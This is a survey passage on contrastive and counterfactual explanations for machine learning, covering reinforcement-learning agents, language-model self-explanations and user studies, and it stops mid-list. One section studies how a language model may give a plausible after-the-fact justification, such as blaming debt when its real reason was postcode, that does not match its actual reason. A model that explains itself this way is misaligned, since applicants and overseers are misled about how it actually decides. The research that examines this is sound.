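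Lists of recorded states also cause problems, because the nearest logged frame in which the agent went right may differ from the current one in the positions of several enemies and shots, most of which don't matter. STACHE tried every nearby state of the taxi, but a program can't try every nearby picture because there are far too many.

Olson and colleagues make a new frame instead. In one example from Space Invaders, the agent moves left and shoots, but in the altered frame, where one enemy has disappeared, it moves right. They presented an early version of the method in *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2019).

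Their system trains several networks around the finished agent:

- An encoder compresses a frame into a short code.
- A generator rebuilds the frame from that code and the agent's probabilities for each action.
- A discriminator tries to work out those probabilities from the code alone, and the encoder learns to stop it from succeeding.

The discriminator was added because the generator ignored the action probabilities in early trials. The code already contained everything needed to rebuild the frame, so changing the probabilities would not have changed the generator's output. Once the encoder has stripped the code of whatever reveals the action, the generator has to get that information from the probabilities.

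To answer a question, the program leaves the code for the background unchanged and adjusts the agent's internal representation until the foil action becomes more likely. It passes the new probabilities to the generator, which draws the matching frame. Another autoencoder restricts the adjusted representations to those that correspond to realistic frames.

Because the program adjusts the agent's internal numbers rather than the frame, someone should also show the agent the finished frame. If the agent doesn't then take the foil action, the frame doesn't answer the question, even if it looks realistic.

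Olson and colleagues tried Dhurandhar and colleagues' method on the same games and got frames full of specks. They found its settings hard to tune for such large pictures, and a penalty that worked on handwritten digits was not enough. In their user studies, the frames from their own method looked real enough to help non-experts pick out a flawed agent. These frames don't show the agent's expected reward for moving left, and the researchers leave such long-term effects to future work.

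### Invented states and reachable ones

A generator can produce a state that could never occur. A program with access to the agent's environment can avoid this by searching only states the agent could reach. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) compares the two approaches on a simulated bike-sharing scheme with five stations. A neural network decides how many bikes to move and between which stations, using 38 features such as the weather and the number of bikes at each station.

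The researchers adapted GANterfactual-RL, a generator, to work on lists of features instead of images. The three versions of RACCER search through sequences of actions. The basic version and RACCER-Advance start from the present state and look for future events that could lead to a different decision. RACCER-Rewind goes back a few steps and looks for what could have gone differently. The study tested all four methods on 100 states in which the choice of action mattered a lot.

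| Method | Preparation | Time per answer | Features changed | Plausible answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | about 14 hours | under 0.001 seconds | 69% | 82% |
| RACCER | none | 191 seconds | 31% | 100% |
| RACCER-Advance | none | 35 seconds | 57% | 100% |
| RACCER-Rewind | none | 71 seconds | 59% | 100% |

An answer counted as plausible if it passed three checks, one of which was that no station held more bikes than it had room for. Almost one in five of the generator's answers failed, because nothing in its design links the number of bikes at a station to the station's capacity. A program could discard these answers automatically, but only if someone had written down the rules they break. The RACCER methods passed because all their states came from the simulator.

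Even the best of these answers is hard to use. It changes 31% of the 38 features, or about 12, and the generator changed about 26. People would have to find the differences themselves, as Miller objected, and then guess which of the 12 mattered. The study didn't test the answers on users. It also accepted any change of action, so it answered "why not something else?" rather than "why not move five bikes to station 3?"

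Reachability changes the question slightly. For the game agent, "if that enemy weren't there" describes the present moment with one thing changed. RACCER-Advance describes a later moment when the agent would decide differently, and other things will also have changed by then. This suits an operator who wants to know when the system will start sending bikes elsewhere, but it explains the present decision less directly.

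### Many near answers

For a network, a search like Wachter's may not find the nearest input. It improves the input in small steps and stops when no small step helps, so it may miss a better input that small steps don't reach. Wachter and colleagues therefore run it from several random starting points and keep the best result. They also suggest showing people several of the results, since someone who can't act on one may be able to act on another.

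*Class-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Counterfactual Explanation Generation* (Saleem, Raza and Williams, 2026) describes two later remedies. DiCE searches for a set of answers that differ from one another. NICE starts from the nearest real example with a different output, which helps make its answers realistic, but it can miss better answers elsewhere. Although methods exist for finding several answers, all four methods in the bike-sharing study gave only one per state.

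People with the same output can also get different answers, and this isn't always a fault. Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can guarantee an answer while using only values that differ from the current ones and giving the same answer to everyone with the same output. For example, if an alarm sounds when two switches match, no single answer can cover both ways of setting it off, because one switch would have to be on if both are off, and off if both are on.

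Saleem and colleagues train an agent to do the searching. It changes one feature at a time and earns 10 points when the model's output flips, minus penalties for the number of features changed and the distance from the original. Once trained, it can find answers for new cases without starting a new search each time. On seven data sets, the agent found significantly more answers that flipped the output when it was given the model's current prediction.

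That comparison also shows that a learned search can fail. A program can catch every failure by running the model on each answer before anyone sees it. The agent is another learned policy, so the researchers used two more explanation methods to find out how it chose which features to change.

### When the network changes

The nearest input with a different output lies right where the output changes, so reaching it takes only a small change, but the new output is fragile. In the lending example, a debt of 10 brings the applicant's score to exactly 20, the lowest that the model approves. If the bank raises the threshold to 21 while the applicant is paying down the debt, it will refuse the loan again.

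A margin gives some protection. If the program had required a score of 22, its answer to the applicant would have been to reduce the debt to 9, which would still have been enough under the new threshold. The κ in Dhurandhar and colleagues' formula can provide such a margin by requiring the new class to win by a chosen amount. However, a margin calls for a larger change than the present model needs.

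Choosing the margin is harder for a network than for the lending formula. Retraining can change the gap between two outputs by different amounts for different inputs, so a margin that is safe for one person may be too small for another. The change is probably largest for inputs unlike anything in the training data, where no examples constrain the network's output. Keeping answers realistic should therefore also help them remain valid after retraining. Saleem and colleagues cite PROPLACE, a 2024 method designed to produce answers that are both realistic and likely to survive retraining.

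An answer that no longer holds after retraining may still have correctly explained the original decision, because that decision came from the earlier model. A bank that also wants the answer to serve as advice could promise to honour it for a few months, even if the model changes.

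## Can a language model answer why and why-not questions about itself?

A language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Anyone can ask it in plain English why it gave an answer and get a reply in plain English, but the reply can be produced in three ways that look the same to the user. The model may simply pass the question to a separate program, which computes the answer. Researchers may compute the answer from outside the model by measuring how parts of the prompt (the text the model received) affected the output. Or the model may write an explanation of itself in the same way it writes any other text.

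### The language model as a go-between

MYCIN interpreted typed questions by matching them against a list of sentence patterns. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes TalkToModel, which uses a language model to interpret them instead. The system answers questions about a different model, such as a classifier that predicts diabetes from a table of patients' measurements.

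In one sample conversation, a user asks what the classifier predicts for patients older than 30, and what it would predict if their body mass index (BMI) rose by 10. The language model translates this into operations in a small programming language: keep the patients over 30, predict, raise BMI by 10, and predict again. Ordinary code runs those operations on the data and the classifier. The share of these patients predicted to have diabetes rises from 53.2% to 69.9%, and the program inserts both figures into a prewritten sentence.

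The language model supplies none of the numbers. It can't write an invalid command, because the program gives zero probability to any word that would break the command language's grammar. It can still mistranslate the question, in which case the user gets a correct answer to a different question. The best version translated 64% to 77% of test questions exactly right, depending on the data set, and 24% to 51% of those that combined operations in ways that weren't in its training data.

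When a user asks a "why" question, TalkToModel estimates how much each feature mattered. It tries several standard estimation methods and keeps the one whose top-ranked features change the prediction most when they are slightly disturbed. When a user asks how to get the other outcome, it runs DiCE, the search for a varied set of changed inputs, so the answer can be only as good as that search. Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a dashboard of charts in a study with 45 healthcare workers. Of the questions they completed, the workers got 91.8% right with TalkToModel and 66.1% right with the dashboard.

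*SimXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, October 2026), a successor to TalkToModel, replaced its translator and ready-made sentences with a single language model of 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which picks one of eleven functions and writes the reply. One function explains why the classifier didn't predict an expected label, and another suggests how to change the input to get a label, so the system handles Lim and Dey's "why not" and "how to" questions separately. If a user has been discussing patient 49 and types "why not healthy?", the language model must take the patient from the earlier conversation and the foil, "healthy", from the question, and call the why-not function with both. If it can't find a detail the function needs, it prompts the user for it.

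Thirty people tried both versions, which used the same classifier and explanation methods. They answered 92.1% of questions correctly with the new version and 59.0% with the old one. The 59.0% is much lower than the figure in TalkToModel's own study, probably in part because that study left out questions people gave up on, and because some of the new questions took several turns to answer.

Because of this flexibility, the reply can now differ from what the function returned. The function's output fully supported 93.6% of replies in one set of test questions and 91.5% in another. Nguyen and colleagues note that this measures only whether the reply matches the function's output. If the function is wrong about the classifier, a reply that matches its output will repeat the mistake. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) divides the work the same way, using a language model to choose the explanation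 method and code to run it on the classifier.

### Why this word rather than that one?

None of this explains the language model that generates the text. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) examine why such a model predicts one next word rather than another. For example, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary methods usually mark "from" as the most important word, since a verb after it must end in "-ing". But that doesn't explain why the model predicts "barking" rather than "crying" or "walking", which have the same ending. The contrastive method marks "dog" when the foil is "crying" and "stop" when the foil is "walking".

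The simplest version blanks out one word of the prompt at a time and measures how much the gap between the two logits shrinks:

importance of a word = (fall in the fact's logit) − (fall in the foil's logit)

Here are some made-up logits for the example.

| Prompt | "barking" | "crying" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Without "dog" | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Without "from" | 3 | 0 | 3 |

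Removing "from" lowers the logit for "barking" by 7 and removing "dog" lowers it by 4, so an answer to "why barking?" ranks "from" above "dog". The contrastive answer subtracts the drop in the alternative word's logit. Removing "from" lowers both logits equally (7 − 7 = 0), so "dog" accounts for the whole gap between them (4 − 1 = 3).

This requires running the model again for every word in the prompt. A faster version uses the gradient of the gap to estimate every word's effect at once. It treats the logits as if they changed linearly, and *Unveiling and Manipulating Prompt Influence in Large Language Models* (2024) criticises it for the resulting error.

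Yin and Neubig tested their methods on sentences in which grammar determines the correct word. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" rules out "herself". For both GPT-2 and a similar model, GPT-Neo, the contrastive methods generally ranked the deciding word higher than non-contrastive methods did, and the non-contrastive methods didn't always beat a random ranking. The advantage tended to grow with the distance between the deciding word and the choice. But the test is valid only if the model uses the grammatically deciding word. If the model relies on something else, a method that highlights that word explains the model's choice incorrectly. GPT-2 does seem to rely on other words sometimes. When it chose a pronoun of the wrong gender, the explanation often highlighted a gender-neutral name in the prompt, or names and pronouns of the other gender.

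The researchers also asked ten graduate students to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. The students were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with an ordinary gradient explanation and 65.6% with a contrastive one. With explanations based on blanking out words, they were right 63.1% of the time with the ordinary version and 64.6% with the contrastive one. The contrastive versions were significantly better, but the gain was small. When GPT-2 had chosen the wrong word, the students did little better than chance even with contrastive explanations (52.3%).

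### Editing the prompt from outside

People usually ask about a whole response, not one word of it. For a text classifier, *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020) trains a second model to make small edits to the text until the classifier outputs the foil, Q, instead of its original output, P. These edits are the answer to "why P and not Q?". The classifier doesn't write any of the explanation.

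With free text, it's less clear what counts as a different output, because almost any change to a prompt alters the wording of the response, usually in ways that don't matter to the person asking. *CELL your Model* (2024) therefore has the user name a quality, such as fairness, and looks for a small change to the prompt that produces a response differing in that quality. If a chatbot gives a biased reply, an edited prompt that gets a fair one shows which words made the difference. The method needs a reliable way to score fairness, since the search will also accept a prompt whose response is scored as fair but isn't.

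### Asking the model itself

Paranjape and colleagues had language models compare right answers with wrong ones, as their annotators had done without being asked. The model completed a sentence contrasting the two options (peanuts are salty while raisins are sweet, for example), then chose between them with that sentence in its prompt. The sentence can influence the choice because it comes first, and researchers can alter it to see whether the choice changes.

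An explanation written after the answer can't have influenced it. Suppose a language model takes over the bank's lending and refuses the applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 15. When he asks why, it replies that his debt was too high. The model could have written the same plausible reply if it had refused him because of his postcode. The reply would then be a justification, in Miller's sense, and would not give the model's actual reason.

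Nguyen and colleagues make this distinction when they criticise ECHO, a similar system in which the language model can try again until the person is satisfied with the answer. This procedure favours plausible answers, and the person could even reject a true one if the model's actual reason was a bad one.

A changed-input answer is easier to check. If the model replies that it would have approved the loan with a debt of 10, someone can submit an application with a debt of 10. The test has four steps:

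1. Give the model a case and record its answer.
2. Ask it to edit the case so that its answer would change, with as small an edit as possible if the test is about size.
3. Give it the edited case in a new conversation and see whether the answer changes.
4. Check whether a smaller edit would also have changed it.

### Does the edit change the answer?

In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) carried out the first three steps on seven open-weight models (models anyone can download) from the Llama 3, Gemma 2, Mistral and DeepSeek-R1 families. The models had between 7 and 70 billion parameters.

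In one example, a Llama model solved a problem about a box of sweets. Someone puts in 2 pounds of jelly beans, adds enough brownies to triple the weight, adds 2 more pounds and then doubles the total, which makes 16 pounds. The researchers asked the model to change the problem so that its answer would be 25. It changed the first 2 pounds to 3, which gives (3 × 3 + 2) × 2 = 22. Given the new problem in a fresh conversation, it answered 26. Starting with 3.5 pounds would have given 25.

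Success depended heavily on the task. For short film reviews that a model had to rate as positive or negative, six of the seven models wrote edits that changed their rating to the target at least 84% of the time. For maths problems, no model succeeded more than 13% of the time. For predicting people's incomes from census records, success rates ranged from 0% to 100%.

Step 3 needs a new conversation because the model could otherwise see which answer it was supposed to reach. With the earlier exchange left in view, the success rate of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model on the maths problems rose from 0% to 86%, but the higher figure shows little about how the model would answer the edited problem without that exchange.

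In Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' table, the larger model did better in 12 of 18 comparisons between two models from the same family, and the smaller in 5, although they write that smaller models tended to succeed more often. The newest study, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026), also found that larger models did better. It tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. On film reviews, the smallest Llama's counterfactuals changed its own rating 4% of the time, and the largest's 89%. Across all the tests, the success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

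Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at finding the evidence behind their own decisions. A simpler explanation, also consistent with their results, is that the models use general information about how reviews work. Replacing "dull" with "enjoyable" throughout a review will probably change the rating given by any competent classifier, so a model could change its own rating this way without using any information about itself. Researchers could test this explanation by checking whether a model's edits change its own answers more often than they change another model's.

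The study does show that a model's explanation can become more plausible to people while becoming less true of the model. In one version of the test, the model first listed the words it said had caused its answer and then edited only those. With this step, the share of the largest Qwen model's edits to film reviews that fell on words people had marked as important rose from 54% to 60%, but the share of edited reviews that changed its rating fell from 94% to 83%.

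### Would a smaller edit have been enough?

Kalyvas and colleagues measured how close each edit stayed to the original, but not whether a smaller edit would have worked. Ordinary text has too many possible edits to check. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, avoided this problem by using cases with only two to four features. One task was to predict whether a house would sell for more than $1.5 million from its floor area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. The researchers had each model judge all 1,600 possible houses, so they could look up the nearest house for which the model gave the other answer.

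The size of an edit was the average, across all features, of each feature's change as a share of its full range. The number of bedrooms ranged from 1 to 5, so adding one bedroom was a change of a quarter of the range. If the other three features stayed the same, the size of the edit was 0.25/4, or 0.0625. The largest possible edit had a size of 1.

The seven models were Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two versions of DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. When the researchers asked only for an edit that would change the answer, the models nearly always succeeded, but with edits much larger than necessary. When the researchers asked for the smallest such edit, the average success rate on the income task fell from 97% to 36%. The table shows the results for o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI.

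| | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Asked for any edit** | | | |
| Distance beyond the nearest edit that works | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Found the nearest edit | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| **Asked for the smallest edit** | | | |
| Distance beyond the nearest edit that works (successful edits only) | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Found the nearest edit | 26% | 24% | 18% |

The large edits are correct but reveal little. When o3 was asked to change a cheaper house into one it would price above $1.5 million, 46% of its answers were the biggest house available, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. It would have priced that house above $1.5 million, as almost anyone would. The small edits are worse because most of them are wrong. When Llama 3.3 70B was asked for the smallest change to a house, its suggestion didn't work about 85% of the time.

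Mayne and colleagues considered two possible causes of the failed edits. When they reworded the income task in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of its failed edits failed every time, so inconsistent answers across wordings don't explain most of those failures. Difficulty comparing distances could explain some failures of the four models without extended reasoning, which picked the closest of four houses only 58% to 72% of the time, but not those of o3, which always picked the closest one.

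The researchers read 30 of the reasoning texts that one DeepSeek-R1 model wrote before its replies and found none in which it tried to predict its own answer. The model compared distances correctly but wrote about the classifier as if it were another system. Instructing it to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

Larger or more capable models didn't do clearly better on this test, although size made a large difference in Kalyvas and colleagues' results. The two findings are compatible because a model can write an obviously positive review from general knowledge, but you can't tell from general knowledge where a particular model stops calling houses cheap.

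Mayne and colleagues suggest that models are bad at this because training teaches them to predict text and solve tasks but doesn't reward them for predicting what they would do in another conversation. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) proposes such a reward. A program changes one factor in a prompt and records whether the model's decision changes. The model earns a reward if its explanation mentions the factor when it mattered and leaves it out when it didn't. The proposal includes a test of whether the training carries over to kinds of edits it didn't include.

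### Can a reader predict the model's other answers?

A general explanation, such as "your debt was too high", doesn't specify a change to the input that researchers could test. They can instead check whether the explanation helps a reader predict what the model will do in other cases. This is counterfactual simulatability, which *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) splits into two measures. Generality is high if the explanation lets the reader predict the model's behavior on a wide range of other inputs. Precision is the extent to which those predictions match what the model does.

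Suppose the lending model still follows the bank's old formula, and its explanation to the refused applicant is that it rejects people whose debt is more than a third of their income. His debt was 37.5% of his income, so the explanation fits his case. A reader would then expect the model to refuse someone with an income of 90 and a debt of 33, which is 36.7%. But that applicant scores 90 − 2 × 33 = 24 and gets the loan. The explanation is general, since it yields a prediction for anyone whose debt is more than a third of their income, but it isn't precise, since that prediction can be wrong.

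Many of a model's answers are easy to guess, so a reader may predict them well without the explanation. In the 2023 study, readers always saw the explanation before predicting. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) has the reader predict once from the original question and answer alone and again with the explanation added, and counts only the improvement as the explanation's effect. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses the same two phases with both people and language models as readers.

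*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) has the broadest results and covers more recent models than the editing tests do. It tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5, Gemini 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, on questions with two possible answers. Reading a model's explanation of its own answer helped another language model predict the first model's answers to related questions, though the study found a lot of room for improvement. These self-explanations helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were more capable.

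The study takes this as a sign that models have some private access to facts about themselves. That may be right, but consistent opinions could produce the same result. A model that rates debt as more important than income will do so both when it decides on loans and when it writes about lending, so its explanation will predict its decisions even if it has no access to how it made them. Another model that refused the same applicant may have different opinions, and its explanation would reflect those.

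This would also fit the results on houses. Opinions about what makes a house expensive are enough to predict many of a model's answers, but not to find the exact size at which its answer changes. A model could therefore do well on simulatability and badly on smallest edits. The two tests have mostly involved different models, so progress between o3 and the later study's models may also explain part of the difference.

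## Do people understand a system better after asking why and why not?

A person can like an explanation, trust the robot more because of it, and still be unable to predict what the robot will do next. Many user studies measure more than one of satisfaction, trust and understanding, and the results don't always agree. The best evidence of understanding comes from giving people a task, such as predicting an agent's next action or spotting a faulty agent, and comparing their performance with that of people who had a different explanation or none.

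In 2009, Lim, Dey and Daniel Avrahami compared "why" and "why not" explanations. More than 200 people saw examples of a system's behaviour with automatically generated explanations, then took a test of how well they understood the system. "Why" explanations led to better understanding and stronger feelings of trust, while "why not" explanations led to lower understanding but still adequate performance. The paper's title, *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems*, does not reflect this difference.

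One possible reason for the gap is that why-not answers from rule-based systems such as MYCIN often give only one failed condition and omit what the system did instead, while a "why" answer lists every condition the rule needed on that occasion.

Madumal and colleagues cite the 2009 experiment for a different finding, that people most want "why" and "why not" explanations. Both findings can be true, since people may well ask for explanations that teach them less.

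### What people say they prefer

van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of prepared explanations for the agent that crosses a grid past a forest, traps and a monster. Participants picked the explanation in each pair that helped them more to understand the agent, then said which properties had guided their choices. They favoured explanations of the whole strategy over explanations of a single action, and explanations with ample information over those with little.

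Some of the examples were contrastive and others listed every consequence, but contrast wasn't among the properties that participants could name. The survey therefore provides little evidence about whether people like contrastive answers. It also didn't test whether such answers help people understand the agent, because nobody had to predict what it would do. The researchers add that the best next move on this grid was usually obvious, so an explanation of a single action may have seemed trivial.

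Mishra and colleagues compared PolicyExplainer's pictures with text from Hayes and Shah's method. Ten computer science graduate students, none of them experts in reinforcement learning, used both systems in varying order. With each system they read nine explanations of the taxi's behaviour, three for each type of question, and told the researchers when they thought they had understood. They then rated the explanations from 1 to 7.

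Every student rated the pictures 6 or 7 for being easy to understand, and none rated the text above 5. Several gave up on some of the text explanations because they were too long. On the text trials they finished, students took an average of 98 seconds for a "why" answer, compared with 40 seconds with pictures. "When" answers took about 56 seconds in both formats.

All ten people preferred the pictures. If each had been equally likely to prefer either system, this would happen in only about one in a thousand such studies (½¹⁰), so the result is unlikely to be luck. But the study is too small to show how common the preference is. If only 74% of such students preferred pictures, all ten people in a study would still prefer them about 5% of the time. A study this small can also miss rare problems. If an explanation seriously misleads one user in twenty, about 60% of groups of ten will include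 nobody it misleads.

The main weakness is that the students judged their own understanding, which a larger sample wouldn't have fixed. The paper concludes that pictures promote understanding better than text, but no one checked whether a student who stopped the clock after 40 seconds had understood the taxi correctly. The students could also consult PolicyExplainer's other panels, which show the agent's states and Q-values, so their ratings covered more than the change from text to pictures. Since both systems answered "why not" questions, the comparison doesn't show whether those answers are useful.

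### Predicting the next action

Madumal and colleagues did test understanding. They split 120 people evenly into four groups and showed them five 15-second clips of the StarCraft agent. One group got no explanations. Another was told which variables an action was likely to increase, in the style of Khan and colleagues. The other two could ask "why" and "why not" and got answers from the causal graph. One of these groups got simple answers, and the other got detailed ones that also included the smaller actions that make up each step.

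Participants then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. They scored 2 points for a correct prediction, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong one. The researchers also rescored the test with 0 for "I don't know", so half of each new score is the number of correct predictions.

| Explanation | Average score (out of 16) | Correct predictions (out of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Causal, simple | 10.90 | 5.45 |
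| Causal, detailed | 10.20 | 5.05 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 | 4.47 |
| None | 8.53 | 4.24 |

Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so the people without explanations had learned very little from watching. The simple causal answers led to about 1.2 more correct predictions out of eight. They were significantly better than both relevant variables and no explanation, but the detailed version wasn't significantly better than either.

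People could ask as many questions as they liked, but those who asked more didn't score higher. Asking may still help, since people who are confused may ask more. The study also can't separate the effects of "why" and "why not" questions, because everyone in the causal groups could ask both. It tested both kinds of answer together with a diagram of the relevant part of the graph.

On a five-point scale, people rated the simple causal answers about a point higher than relevant variables for having enough detail, and also significantly higher for being complete and satisfying. But they didn't rate their understanding significantly higher, even though they predicted better. By contrast, PolicyExplainer's students rated their understanding highly, but nobody tested it.

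The causal answers had no significant effect on trust, measured by how confident people felt in the agent and how predictable, reliable and safe they found it. The researchers suggest that people may need more interaction with the agent to trust it, or that it was "simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player". If it wasn't trustworthy, a good explanation shouldn't have raised trust in it. Likewise, the rise in trust in the 2009 experiment was an improvement only if that system was trustworthy.

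### The contrast or the whole policy?

None of these studies compared contrastive explanations with non-contrastive ones. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) made this comparison for descriptions of an entire policy in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* They invented two players, Alice and Bob, who move around a 20-by-20 maze. Participants memorised Alice's policy, which is to go up in the lower half of the maze, go down in the upper half, and stay put if something blocks the way. They then used a decision tree to work out what Bob would do in a marked square.

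The tree came in two forms. In the complete form, each leaf gave Bob's action. In the contrastive form, a leaf gave Bob's action only if it differed from Alice's:

complete explanation of state s = Bob's action in s

contrastive explanation of state s = Bob's action in s if Alice would act differently, otherwise "same as Alice"

Suppose Bob does what Alice does, except that he goes right in the three leftmost columns. The contrastive tree needs only one test and two leaves, "right" and "same as Alice". The complete tree also has to include Alice's policy, including what happens when something is in the way, and needs five leaves. If Bob's policy had little in common with Alice's, the contrastive tree would be no smaller, and people would still have to remember Alice's policy.

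Narayanan and colleagues therefore varied the size of both trees. Small trees had four or five leaves and large ones had nine or ten. They generated Bob's policies at random and picked some where both trees were small, some where both were large, and some where only one was small. Each person answered eight questions, four with each form. Because the researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed and expected most answers to be right, their main measure was response time. They also asked how hard each question felt.

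| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Faster | Felt easier | Accuracy, complete | Accuracy, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| small | small | no clear difference | complete | 86% | 80% |
| small | large | complete | complete | 83% | 72% |
| large | small | no clear difference | no clear difference | 84% | 92% |
| large | large | complete | no clear difference | 90% | 80% |

The complete tree did better on at least one measure whenever it was no larger than the contrastive tree. The contrastive tree never did significantly better. Its best result was in the third row, where it was about half the size of the complete tree and accuracy was eight points higher. With about 50 people answering one question of each kind, a difference of that size could easily be chance.

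The study excluded 36 of its 87 participants because they failed the practice questions twice, which left 51. The researchers acknowledge that the results may hold only for people who are comfortable with such a task. The study therefore doesn't show which form would have suited the people who struggled with decision trees.

It isn't clear why the contrastive trees did worse. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping Alice's policy in mind takes effort. Of the 51, 50 correctly recalled her policy halfway through, so memory wasn't the problem, but applying the policy to a particular square still adds a step. If that step slowed people down, questions that ended at "same as Alice" should have taken longer than questions that ended at an action. The appendix lists a test of "contrast reference impact" that found no significant effect. If it made this comparison, as its name suggests, the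 extra step isn't the whole explanation. Having to watch for two kinds of leaf may instead have slowed people down.

The researchers expect contrastive explanations to compare more favourably with complete trees when the trees become too large to follow. They limited the trees to sizes that fit on a screen and that people could use correctly. A tree for a real policy may need hundreds of leaves, and people might then read only a short list of how the policy differs from one they already know.

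This experiment also put the contrastive form at a disadvantage compared with a real "why not?" question. Someone who asks that question already has a foil in mind, whereas participants in the maze had learned the foil a few minutes earlier and had no reason to expect Bob to behave like Alice. The trees also could not show why Bob followed his rules, because the rules were random.

### Seeing what the other action leads to

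In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) tested whether people can work out an agent's priorities. They trained three agents to drive on a simulated motorway, each with different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the rightmost lane. Participants watched four scenes for each agent and then answered questions such as whether it gave higher priority to speed or to changing lanes.

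Some people saw only clips of the agent driving. Others also saw a red rectangle that showed where the car would have gone over the next few steps if it had started with its second-best action. A third group saw bars that split the agent's expected reward into the three types, as in the method of Juozapaitis and colleagues. A fourth group saw both the rectangle and the bars. The first study analysed the answers of 115 people, who each saw one type of explanation. In the second, 49 people each saw all three explanations, each with a different agent.

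| | Correct, first study | Satisfaction out of 7, first study | Correct, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips only | 31% | 5.4 | (not tested) |
| Outcome of the other action | 42% | 4.9 | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 5.1 | 48% |
| Outcome and reward bars | 64% | 5.3 | 63% |

The combination was significantly better than either explanation alone in both studies, and the two single explanations didn't differ significantly. Either explanation alone may not have helped much. The example question in the paper has two possible answers, so guessing would get about half of such questions right, and people given one explanation got fewer than half right. The paper still describes their scores as better than random, which would make sense only if many of the real questions offered more than two choices.

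Amitai and colleagues argue that the two explanations complement each other, since people can use the video to answer "what if?" and the bars to answer "why?". Someone watching the car move right can't tell from the video whether it moved to be in that lane or just to have a clear road. A tall bar for lane changes, in turn, doesn't show what the agent does to earn that reward. Another, simpler reason may be that only the people who got both explanations could compare the two actions' rewards. Judging by a caption, the bars on their own covered only the chosen action, while the combined version had bars for both.

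People's opinions didn't match these scores. Those who saw only the clips got the fewest answers right and reported the highest average satisfaction, although the differences in satisfaction weren't significant. In the second study, 28 of the 49 participants ranked the outcome video first and 26 ranked the combination last, even though they had scored best with the combination. One said it was too confusing. The combination always came last in the session, which may have made it seem more tiring and may also have improved its scores through practice. Practice can't explain the first study's results, because each person used only one type of explanation.

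The paper also shows how much the results depend on the scene. A car that makes one odd move can often return to its original path within a few seconds, and then the two videos look nearly the same. For this reason, Amitai and colleagues dropped one way of picking scenes. When they picked scenes by how often the agent encountered them, people given either explanation alone did worse than chance on the less informative scenes, and only people given both did better than chance.

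### Finding a fault

An engineer or a buyer may care more about whether an agent is flawed than about predicting what it will do. Olson and colleagues tested whether altered Space Invaders frames help with this. They told non-experts that one of two agents was flawed and asked them to identify it, first after watching the agents play and again after seeing additional frames. One group saw altered frames made by the generator, and another saw the most similar real frames in which the agent acted differently. The generated frames helped people identify the flawed agent.

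*ACTER* (2024) tested explanations that show which earlier actions could have prevented an agent's failure. Sixty people in two groups tried to diagnose and correct an agent's failures. One group learned which past action to change and what to do instead, while the other learned only which action to change. The full explanation didn't help non-experts diagnose or correct failures better than the partial one.

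Both groups knew where the mistake was, so the result doesn't show that people would have done equally well with no explanation. It suggests that naming the better action adds little if a person can't see how it leads to a better outcome. The task required people to reason about long chains of events, which the study gives as a possible reason for the result. Olson and colleagues' participants only had to notice in a single frame that an agent was responding to the wrong things or ignoring something important.

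The choice of comparison also matters in *RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023). Participants saw ten game states for each agent, along with altered states in which it would have acted differently, and then predicted its actions in new states. Those who saw RACCER's reachable states were right 76% of the time. But the study compared RACCER with another generator of altered states, so it can't show how well people would have predicted without any altered states. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), which leaves user tests of its own answers to future work, cites this experiment as evidence that counterfactual explanations can improve people's understanding. The comparison supports that claim only if "improve" means "improve on the other method".

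### Learning to decide without the machine

The largest of the recent experiments measured whether people became better at the task themselves. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024; appeared at a conference in 2025), Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues had 628 people recommend exercises for others. Some of the participants had advice from an AI system.

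Suppose the system recommends swimming to someone who wants to lose weight and has sore knees, but most people would have recommended running. An ordinary explanation lists all the benefits of swimming, including that it burns energy, strengthens the heart and spares the knees. A contrastive explanation mentions only that swimming spares the knees, because running provides the other benefits equally well. To produce contrastive explanations, the system needs a second model that predicts what an average person would choose. The system compares that choice with its own, and a language model turns the difference into a readable explanation.

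Participants were in one of five groups:

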